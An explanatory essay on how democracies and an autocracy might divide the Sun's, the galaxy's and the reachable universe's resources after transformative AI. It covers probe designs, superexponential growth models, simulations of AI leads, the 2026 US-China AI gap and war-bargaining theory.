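# How rival powers might divide cosmic resources after transformative AI

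## What there is to divide, and how fast it could be reached

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth, which make up almost everything that anyone could ever use. If several rival powers became able to settle space at about the same time, it would be unclear who would control these resources. This question matters most to people who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up technology and industry at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because such AI might make large-scale settlement possible while Earth still has several independent governments.

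Suppose a group of democracies produces 70% of the world's economic output and a regional autocracy produces the other 30%. (A regional autocracy is a state or bloc that is ruled by one person or a small group and controls part of the Earth while independent rivals remain.) Both powers learn to build machines that copy themselves from rock and sunlight, and both start sending them into space. What share of the resources within reach does the autocracy end up with?

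An obvious guess is that the autocracy will control 30% of space resources, matching its *starting share*, which is its fraction of world output or usable resources when large-scale settlement begins. If every power's share of space resources matches its starting share, the outcome is a *proportional division*. The autocracy might also get almost nothing or almost everything, and the rest of the subject is about which of these outcomes is likely. "Share" here means control of physical resources, regardless of how they are used.

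The starting share may also be quite different from today's share of world output. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of what they produce and may care less about environmental rules. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such regimes could be beaten to advanced AI but still become the dominant industrial powers. So an autocracy with 30% of the world economy now could have a considerably larger or smaller share by the time anyone launches.

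### The Sun, the galaxy and the reachable universe

The nearest large resource is the Sun, which gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about half a billionth, based on figures in Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Human civilisation uses about 12 trillion watts, so the Sun's output is some thirty trillion times what people use now. The usual proposal for capturing much of that output is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Even 1% of the Sun's output is twenty million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

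The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, which together emit about 100 billion times as much power as the Sun.

Beyond that is the reachable universe, the region that a craft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach, given that space is expanding. Ord calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Its total starlight is only about a billion times the Milky Way's, which implies that its average galaxy is much fainter than ours. In the two-power case, a proportional division would give the autocracy about 6 billion galaxies, and even a 1% share would give it 200 million.

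Starlight is a convenient measure of the available energy, but probably an underestimate. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lives. Matter can turn 5.7% of its mass into light as it falls into a black hole, so a civilisation that learned to exploit this would get far more energy from each star than by collecting its light. However, about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may never be worthwhile.

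### Why there is an outer limit, and what waiting costs

Space between distant galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. A craft heading for a far galaxy therefore has a growing gap to cross. Measure its progress against the galaxies themselves, as if they were marks on a grid, and each further year of travel gets it past fewer marks than the year before. Added up over all future time, those shrinking steps come to a finite distance. For a signal moving at light speed $c$ and leaving at the present time $t_0$, the distance is

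$$r = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

where $a(t)$ is the size of space relative to today. In the standard model of cosmology $a(t)$ ends up growing exponentially, doubling about every 12 billion years, so the integral converges. Its value is the 16.5 billion light years given above. Light that leaves the Earth today will never catch a galaxy that now lies beyond that distance.

The limit also moves inward by about one light year per year. Each year, roughly three more of the 20 billion reachable galaxies pass permanently out of reach, a loss of about one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain within reach.

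Ord concludes that there is almost no reason to rush. If waiting a year improved the speed of the craft, or the chance of surviving until launch, by even one part in 5 billion, the improvement would make up for the delay. This is convincing for a single civilisation with no rivals. If there are two rivals, a side that waits a year loses whatever the other takes in that year, and cosmic expansion adds very little to that loss.

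The calculation assumes, as Ord acknowledges, that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Under some changes in density, the expansion would still accelerate and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. If the acceleration stopped, that limit would disappear, and an expanding power could in principle keep reaching new galaxies until it met someone else.

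### How settlement by probe is supposed to work

Later writers rely heavily on a design for intergalactic travel that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out in *Eternity in six hours*. They were interested in why we see no sign of aliens, which is harder to explain if travel between galaxies is easy, because civilisations in millions of other galaxies would then have had time to reach us. To show that it is easy, they worked out how humans might do it.

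The basic vehicle is a self-replicating probe, an uncrewed craft that builds copies of itself and an industrial base from material at its destination. "Eternity in Six Hours" calls the part that does the copying the replicator, and its main model assumes one weighing 30 grams. The estimate draws on living things. A small acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. DNA can store nearly 10²¹ bits per gram, so a few grams would hold both the blueprints and the AI to carry them out. As an upper bound, the paper uses a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that made very conservative assumptions, with a replicator that weighed 500 tons and took 500 years to copy itself.

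Stopping is harder than starting. A fixed launcher at home, such as a long electromagnetic gun, can bring the probe up to speed without the probe carrying any fuel for the purpose. At the far end there is no launcher, so the probe has to bring a rocket. The mass it needs at launch is

$$m_0 = m_1 \exp\left(\frac{c}{u}\,\mathrm{artanh}\frac{\Delta v}{c}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the 30 grams that must arrive, $\Delta v$ is the speed to shed, and $u$ is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. The exponential is brutal. A nuclear fission rocket that can stop 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tons. Make its exhaust a tenth slower and the same formula gives about 140 tons. Antimatter fuel does far better, at around 3 kilograms to stop from 99% of light speed, if anyone can make and store it. For the most distant galaxies a probe might need almost no rocket at all, because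 the expansion of space would slow it down along the way.

Probes must also survive collisions with dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe survives any weaker impact and is destroyed by any stronger one. They also assume that it folds down to a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. They calculate that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the farthest targets for one to be expected to arrive, and round this up to 40 per galaxy. Slower probes are at less risk, and two per galaxy are enough. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so they concede that launching everything directly from the Sun may not work and that the programme may need a few staging posts outside the galaxy.

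The energy comes from a Dyson swarm built out of Mercury over about three decades. The calculation assumes that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light into useful power and that the launcher wastes half of what it receives. The table gives the result for each braking method. The launch times are how long the swarm would have to put all its power into the project.

| Braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass per probe | Target galaxies | Probes sent | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
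|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title is for the fusion case, which takes the most energy of the four. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that less than a minute of sunlight would be enough to launch 10 billion probes, but they assume one-kilogram probes, one probe per galaxy, and no energy lost in the launcher. The table's figure of 4.1 billion galaxies is lower than Ord's 20 billion mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. Their probes also lose speed as they coast, so they can't reach as far.

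On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, sets up solar collectors, and extracts material from the rock to build more machines. Those machines build a Dyson swarm around the local star, and the swarm then powers probes to the other stars of that galaxy at roughly the same time. Two or three generations of copying would cover nearly every star. Most targets in this model get their probe directly from the first launch site, whereas older models had settlers hop to the nearest star, stop for a while, and hop again. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this matters politically because probes sent in one short burst might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and the decision could be hard to reverse. This leaves open whether the claims would last.

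### Which steps are physics and which are assumed

The energy figures follow from well-established physics. A kilogram moving at 99% of light speed has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun gives off in under two billionths of a second. The rocket equation is equally well established, and so is the existence of self-copying machines in general, since bacteria are an example.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume nearly everything about the hardware. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can turn an asteroid into a copy of itself, let alone one of 30 grams. Nobody has launched anything remotely that fast, or made a device that works after coasting for a billion years. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They assume that people can eventually do under their own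 control whatever nature already does, and that people can automate any task they can perform. They say that showing a machine is possible is much easier than saying when, how or whether anyone will build it. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg later described the design as an existence proof that he and Armstrong had not optimised for speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg also say the design is weakest on rocket efficiency and dust. The dust estimate, too, has an exponential effect. With ten times as many dangerous grains, each distant galaxy would require roughly 700 trillion probes instead of 31, and they accept that reaching beyond the Local Group would then be a problem. Thin gas is another hazard inside a galaxy. Sandberg calculates that at about 86% of light speed, protons would strike the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight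 near the Earth. A thick shield might cope with that, but it would add mass that the rocket then has to stop.

These uncertainties matter little to whether a civilisation could ever spread across the reachable universe. If the 30-gram replicator is impossible and the 500-ton version is the best anyone can build, the launch would take centuries or millennia, but in a thousand years cosmic expansion removes only about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies from reach. Between two rivals, however, the difference in launch time could be decisive. A power that could finish its launches in an afternoon might act before anyone else had time to respond, whereas rivals would have plenty of time to notice a programme that needed a whole star for a thousand years.

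### Why AI might bring this forward

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humans could plausibly have AI and self-replicating machines within the next few millennia. If it took that long, today's political map would be irrelevant. Present-day rivals are worth considering only because AI might shorten the schedule enormously.

MacAskill and Moorhouse first argue that AI could greatly speed up technological progress. In early 2025 they estimated that the research work AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, because of more chips and more efficient models. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does about as much research as people do, its growth will largely determine how fast total research effort grows. Their model of technological progress assumes that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and that people working in parallel get in each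 other's way. Even so, a 600-fold increase in total research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of progress in that time. Their cautious projection for the decade after AI catches up with human researchers is a ten-million-fold increase.

In a stronger version of the argument, AI improves AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the improvement accelerates if doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. Each advance then leads to a bigger one until another constraint slows progress. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that this condition holds, though it may not. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of such an accelerating loop at roughly even, but their case for a century of progress in a decade does not depend on it.

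The second stage is industrial. Factories today need people, so a shortage of people eventually limits what another factory can add. If robots can do the work, including making more robots and power plants, that limit goes away and industry can keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output might double every few years or even every few months. Going from today's 12 trillion watts to the full output of the Sun takes about 45 doublings. That would take about a thousand years if energy use grew at 3% a year, but only 45 years if it doubled every year, which is within the lifetime of a state or of a ruler who takes power young. Getting off the planet is already becoming cheaper too. 80,000 Hours reports that launching a kilogram cost about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

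By mid-2026 people were trying to put firmer numbers on the industrial stage. In July, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, for *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. This is better than guessing because it starts from existing factories and materials. The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed that such growth is possible while giving very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculation assumes free labour and the tables can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

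A more specific reason to doubt that probes would quickly follow transformative AI is that research needs experiments as well as thought, and some experiments are slow or have to happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in part, that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for fields that hardly move, so the decade could still contain a century of progress on average. That is reasonable as a claim about the average, but a probe needs every part to work, so its date depends on whichever part is ready last. Extra thinking does least to speed up several of the steps that might finish last: storing antimatter, firing objects at close to the speed of light, and above all making a machine that still works after a journey of millions or billions of years. Engineers could bombard samples with radiation and simulate the rest, but they couldn't run a full-length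 test flight, however much research labour they had.

Industry within the solar system requires much less. It needs robots, collectors and launch vehicles, and its builders can repair what breaks. It could plausibly arrive decades before the first serious probe, and the 70-to-30 split between the two powers might change a great deal in that time.

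## The view that one power takes nearly everything

A power could gain nearly all cosmic resources by conquering its rivals, but it might also do so without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for the peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain this advantage by outgrowing everyone else, rather than through military force, and then make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources. He describes the essay as speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

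### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. When blocs grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of total output stay the same. If one bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, then after both grow tenfold they have 600 and 400, and the larger still has 60%.

Davidson thinks AI could make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate rises as the economy grows. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can be spent on more of them, which produces more output, and a bigger economy also pays for more research. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

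He models each country's output with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the country's starting output, $t$ is time, and $k$ is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment works out as $kY$, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The effect on shares is easier to see with the equation turned upside down:

$$\frac{1}{Y(t)} = \frac{1}{Y_0} - kt$$

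In any given period, $1/Y$ falls by the same amount for every country, so the difference between two countries' values of $1/Y$ stays constant. For the blocs that start at 60 and 40, the difference is 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the larger bloc reaches 600, $1/Y$ for the smaller one is 1/600 + 1/120 = 1/100. The smaller bloc's output is then 100, and the larger bloc has 600 of the total 700, or about 86%. The same calculation gives the larger bloc about 98% when it has grown a hundredfold. However large its rival becomes, the smaller bloc's output stays below 120, three times its starting level.

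The table sets $k$ so that the larger bloc starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller one at 2%.

| Larger bloc has grown | Years elapsed | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| Twofold | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| A hundredfold | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

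Nearly all of the divergence comes late. The larger bloc gains only seven percentage points in almost 17 years, so an observer at that point might reasonably conclude that shares were fairly stable. If the democracies instead start with 70% and the autocracy with 30%, the autocracy's share falls to 6.5% by the time the democracies have grown tenfold and to 0.7% by the time they have grown a hundredfold.

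The equation can't hold forever, because in this example it gives infinite output after 33 years and four months. Davidson needs it to hold only until output is doubling every couple of years or faster, and he thinks technology at its limits might allow doublings within weeks. Earth has room for much of this growth. A hundredfold increase in energy use would still take only about 1% of the sunlight reaching the planet, so one bloc could pull far ahead before anyone had settled much of space.

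The result also depends on how strongly growth accelerates. If the growth rate rose with the square root of output instead of in proportion to it, the larger bloc would have about 75% of combined output after growing tenfold and 91% after growing a hundredfold. Its share would still rise, but the smaller bloc would have about 9% at that point instead of 2%.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it grew entirely on its own resources. But countries trade, and a group that trades freely grows more like a single economy. The US produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc three times its size, which would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

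The US and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the US could exceed half alone if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US from 25% to about 70%. The eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from one-third to eight-thirds, since eight times 25% is more than 100%. The same rise in that ratio would take an autocracy that led in AI from 30% of world output to 77%.

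A bloc with more than half of world output might still depend on outsiders for things it can't make. Computer chips are the clearest case, because the essential steps in making them are spread over several countries. If the US suddenly stopped trading, it might have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that even if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share and could still outgrow the others. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. With output doubling every year or even every week, it would soon make up the lost output.

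This reply depends on both sides losing about equally. If the larger bloc's output falls to a third, from 60 to 20, while the smaller bloc's only halves, from 40 to 20, the larger bloc loses its lead. A leader that specialised in AI and bought its machinery abroad could easily lose more than its rival.

### Copying

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology by trade, copying or theft. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and later China grew faster than the US for decades. In the extreme case where every discovery spread immediately, each country's growth would depend on the whole world's output, and the blocs would stay at 60 and 40.

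AI seems easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any model that a company sells access to. Spies and hackers can steal secrets, and anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart.

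Davidson also thinks ordinary commerce would spread the technology. Suppose American companies have superhuman AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies would make the most money by selling their AI's services abroad. The AI might then teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American companies compete for this business, their German customers might keep most of the profit. A government could ban the sales, but that would cost its companies a lot of revenue and might hand the customers to Chinese competitors.

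A leading country might limit the spread of its technology if its companies bought up factories abroad or instructed their AIs not to help foreigners copy it. Davidson raises both as open questions. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is unsure how hard that would be, whether any country would try, and whether diffusion would keep the US or a US-led bloc below 90% of world output.

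Even a bloc that could do this might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody does it at all. Davidson offers four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might help them make binding promises not to split again. A shared ideology might hold them together. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing. The point about government would apply to a single autocratic state, but much less to an alliance of autocrats, each of whom could be in the next group to lose out.

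### Whether an autocracy could keep its technology to itself

An autocracy looks better suited to this effort than a democracy. It can forbid profitable exports without winning over voters or companies, and it can make its population accept a few years of hardship. Davidson says many Americans would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade and making everyone poorer so that the US could dominate. One way he imagines the US doing so is through a coup by a small group, which would turn the country already in the lead into an autocracy. With obedient AIs running the government and much of the economy, such a group could have unprecedented control over what left the country.

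Even an autocracy that can keep secrets would need to pass half of world output, alone or with partners, before cutting itself off could help it outgrow the rest. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc that cut itself off with 30% would fall behind, and secrecy would mainly deprive it of trade and of other people's inventions. The democracies already produce more than half of world output, and the US has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Davidson thinks a US-led bloc extending those controls is probably the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest.

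China's recent behaviour doesn't fit the picture of a secretive autocracy either. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). China also has dozens of strong AI developers, while America has three leaders (Gul, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026), so the competition that spreads technology from American companies exists there too. But this is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. Giving models away is a good way for a follower to win users, and a government that thought it was about to dominate the world economy might stop the practice.

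A single company would have less trouble with coordination than any country. Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the world, if it gained a monopoly on the best AI and used it to build factories before competitors caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work, which would be far too slow. He later decided monthly doubling was more plausible, because AI might have improved a great deal by then. The company would also need its own government not to intervene throughout this period.

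### Making a temporary lead permanent

Economic dominance on Earth might not last, because a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others could then catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent them from catching up by claiming space resources. Suppose the US has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it claims the solar system's resources while it is ahead, its rivals may later match its technology but will have much less energy and material to use it on.

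One power can take nearly everything even if each power claims space only in proportion to its output, depending on when they make their claims. In the 60-to-40 example, the larger bloc gets 60% of the solar system if both sides claim their shares at the beginning, and 98% if they wait until the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold.

Davidson also considers the stronger possibility that a country with perhaps 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the solar system. The Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that a country which took all the rest would control more than 99.9% of all resources. He thinks it could plausibly then control everything beyond the solar system too. The country would need a first-mover advantage (a gain from starting earlier that a later starter of equal strength can't recover) or some other winner-takes-all effect.

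Davidson doesn't settle whether any such effect exists. We would naturally expect a country with 60% of output to get about 60% of the new resources, especially as the others would realise that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. The leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth, which would give them less reason to resist. But it would have to keep that promise even after its power had grown enormously, and a rival able to launch its own machines would be foolish to rely on it. The winner-takes-all version therefore needs a physical reason why the second power to arrive can't get its share, and Davidson's economic argument doesn't provide one.

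### When an early AI lead grows

Both arguments start from a lead that is large or at least growing. Sytsma (2026) built a model of two competing blocs for the research organisation RAND to find out when an early lead in AI would last. The paper's title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, refers to a situation in which economic feedback widens the gap faster than the follower can close it. The term doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

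The simplest version of the model tracks the gap in AI quality between the two blocs, $\Delta x$, and the gap in how widely they use AI, $\Delta z$. Both gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps multiply the ratio between the blocs by the same factor.

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

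If followers catch up by copying, $\lambda_x$ is negative, and a value of −0.14 would halve the quality gap in about five years. If having better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, $\lambda_x$ can be positive, and the quality gap then widens on its own. The term $\lambda_z$ is always negative, because followers also catch up in how widely they use AI. The effect of wider use on the quality of a bloc's AI is measured by $\beta$, and the effect of better AI on how widely the bloc uses it is measured by $\rho$. Even when both $\lambda$ terms are negative, the gaps keep widening if $\beta\rho$ is greater than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$. The full model adds hardware, so a leader can also spend its extra income on more chips and data centres.

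Because the right parameter values are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The blocs converged in about 21% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would give the leader about 99% of their combined income if the blocs had equal populations. In the remaining 28% or so, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Even a three-month lead could produce an extreme gap. Longer leads made such gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

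The simulations are much better evidence that dominance depends on self-reinforcing AI progress than that dominance is likely, so these figures should not be read as a 50% chance of it. About 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from runs in which progress was self-reinforcing, and the range Sytsma assumed for $\lambda_x$, from −0.30 to 0.50, puts about five-eighths of all runs in that group. These shares imply that roughly 78% of the self-reinforcing runs reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the rest.

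The model may also make catching up too hard. Even the fastest copying it allows takes more than two years to halve a quality gap, which looks slow for AI. The model also has no explicit trade in goods, and it assumes that copying doesn't get proportionally easier as the gap grows. Sytsma says relaxing this last assumption could keep the gap finite, though very large, instead of letting it widen without limit.

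Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package, which restricted the leader's chips and supply chains and slowed its research, prevented about 93% of the hundredfold gaps when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but only about 12% when it was. Acting earlier helped, and often mattered more than acting forcefully. A follower would therefore have to make its most important decisions while the gap still looked manageable.

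### How far ahead anyone is now

In 2026 the United States had the best AI models, and estimates usually put China, its closest competitor, some months behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that V4 was eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, CAISI (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier.

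Estimates of America's AI lead over China swung sharply with each release. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. Government testers then examined the model's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Chris McGuire, they found it about six months behind. He puts the overall gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

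By autumn the measures differed even more. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. In early December the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?"), reported that the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47. The index had switched to harder tests in October. Easy tests can hide a gap because every good model does well on them, and one Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests fell well down the list under the new ones.

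Copying did much to keep the gap small. According to Qi, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 accounts linked to three Chinese developers. This was apparently distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The companies haven't confirmed all the details. McGuire reports that the White House said Moonshot had also trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. So diffusion continued despite export controls, which supports Davidson's main doubt. But McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that China was becoming more dependent on American technology to keep its position. A leader that tried harder might therefore achieve more.

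Qi suspects the pattern is changing. American companies are getting stricter about distillation while using their own models to build the next ones. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason. This is some evidence for the self-reinforcing progress that Sytsma's most extreme results depend on, but it covers only one company, and Chinese developers can also use AI in their research. Qi doesn't think the evidence yet shows a lasting difference in speed.

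A lag measured in months can also understate how much a gap has widened. Suppose a laggard starts seven months behind, and the leader then doubles its speed for a year while the laggard keeps to the old pace. At the end of the year, the laggard is where the leader was only nine and a half months earlier. But at the old pace it would need nineteen months to reach the leader's current position, up from seven at the start.

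A lead in AI models also doesn't translate directly into a lead in output. If two economies doubled every year and one ran seven months behind the other in everything, the leader would be about 1.5 times as large, a 60-to-40 split. If they doubled every month, the leader would be 128 times as large. But a country can be behind in AI and ahead in factories. Davidson thinks China could exceed half of world output if it took the lead in AI, especially if building the most advanced systems required a huge industrial effort.

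Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the largest autocracy is behind in AI. If Davidson's growth argument is right, its share of output would therefore shrink. That would give it strong reasons to keep copying, to stay part of world trade, and to start claiming space early, while its share was still large. In the 70-to-30 example, claims made in proportion to output would give it 30% of the solar system at the start but less than 1% after the democracies had grown a hundredfold. It is less clear whether the autocracy could start early, since cheap launches and self-copying machines would probably come from the same growth that was shrinking its share.

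## The view that each power keeps roughly its starting share

Any good reasons an autocracy has to claim space early also apply to its rivals. Powers that start at about the same time with about the same machines would find it hard to shut each other out. They could also foresee and resist an attempt to take everything, and a leader who expected resistance might prefer to divide space rather than fight over it. On this view, an autocracy that begins with 30% of the world's output ends up with about 30% of space.

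### Why rivals would start together

Machines that can turn an asteroid into more machines could presumably do much the same with rock on Earth. A power that had them could make its whole economy double quickly, and every rival that had them would have to do the same or fall behind. An economy growing at 3% a year grows about 19-fold in a century, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. A government that chose not to grow for that year would give up roughly as much growth as a country that chose not to grow from 1926 to 2026. Nobody would choose that, so long gaps shouldn't open between powers that have the technology.

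One power is also unlikely to get a long head start in secret. Self-copying industry in space would probably need a research programme larger than Apollo, and rivals would notice a programme that large well before it produced results.

This is convincing about delays that governments choose. But a government can also be late because it doesn't yet know how to build the machines. Suppose that, in the 70-to-30 example, both economies grow exponentially at the same rate, but the autocracy starts late. Its share is then

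$$s = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 2^{L/D}}$$

where $L$ is the length of its delay and $D$ is the time output takes to double. A delay of half a doubling cuts its share from 30% to 23%, one doubling to 18%, and six doublings to 0.7%. Six months, roughly China's lag in AI in 2026, is half a doubling if output doubles every year and six doublings if it doubles every month. So the faster the growth, the less anyone would choose to wait, but the more an involuntary delay would cost.

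A smaller power could also gain by investing a larger fraction of its output in space. Powers that start at the same time keep their starting shares only if they also make similar efforts. An autocracy with 30% of output that puts a tenth of it into space industry matches democracies that have the other 70% and put in a little over 4% of theirs. If the democracies were busy competing on Earth, or their voters wanted the money spent on something else, the autocracy could get half of the new resources without any technological lead.

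### What each side could gain by fighting

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out what is now the standard bargaining model of war. Its central idea is that war destroys things, so there is usually some division that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose the two powers quarrel over the solar system, treated as 100 units of resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The democracies have a 70% chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average, a fight would leave the democracies with 70 − 10 = 60 units and the autocracy with 30 − 10 = 20. Both do better with any division that gives the democracies more than 60 and the autocracy more than 20. The autocracy's share could therefore be between 20% and 40%, and its starting share is in the middle of that range.

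More generally, if the autocracy would win with probability $q$, and fighting would cost it $c_A$ and the democracies $c_D$ (as fractions of the total), both sides prefer any autocratic share $s$ in the range

$$q - c_A < s < q + c_D$$

This formula does not include economic output. The division depends on the autocracy's odds of winning a fight and how much each side would suffer in one, and these may be quite different from the autocracy's share of the world economy.

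| Assumption | Autocracy's chance of winning | Cost to autocracy | Cost to democracies | Autocratic shares both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds match output | 30% | 10 | 10 | 20–40% |
| Odds follow the square of output | 16% | 10 | 10 | 6–26% |
| Autocracy bears damage more easily | 30% | 5 | 30 | 25–60% |
| Fighting is nearly free | 30% | 1 | 1 | 29–31% |
| Fighting ruins both | 30% | 80 | 80 | 0–100% |

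In the second row, a larger economy brings a more than proportional military advantage, and the democracies would no longer accept a 30% share for the autocracy.

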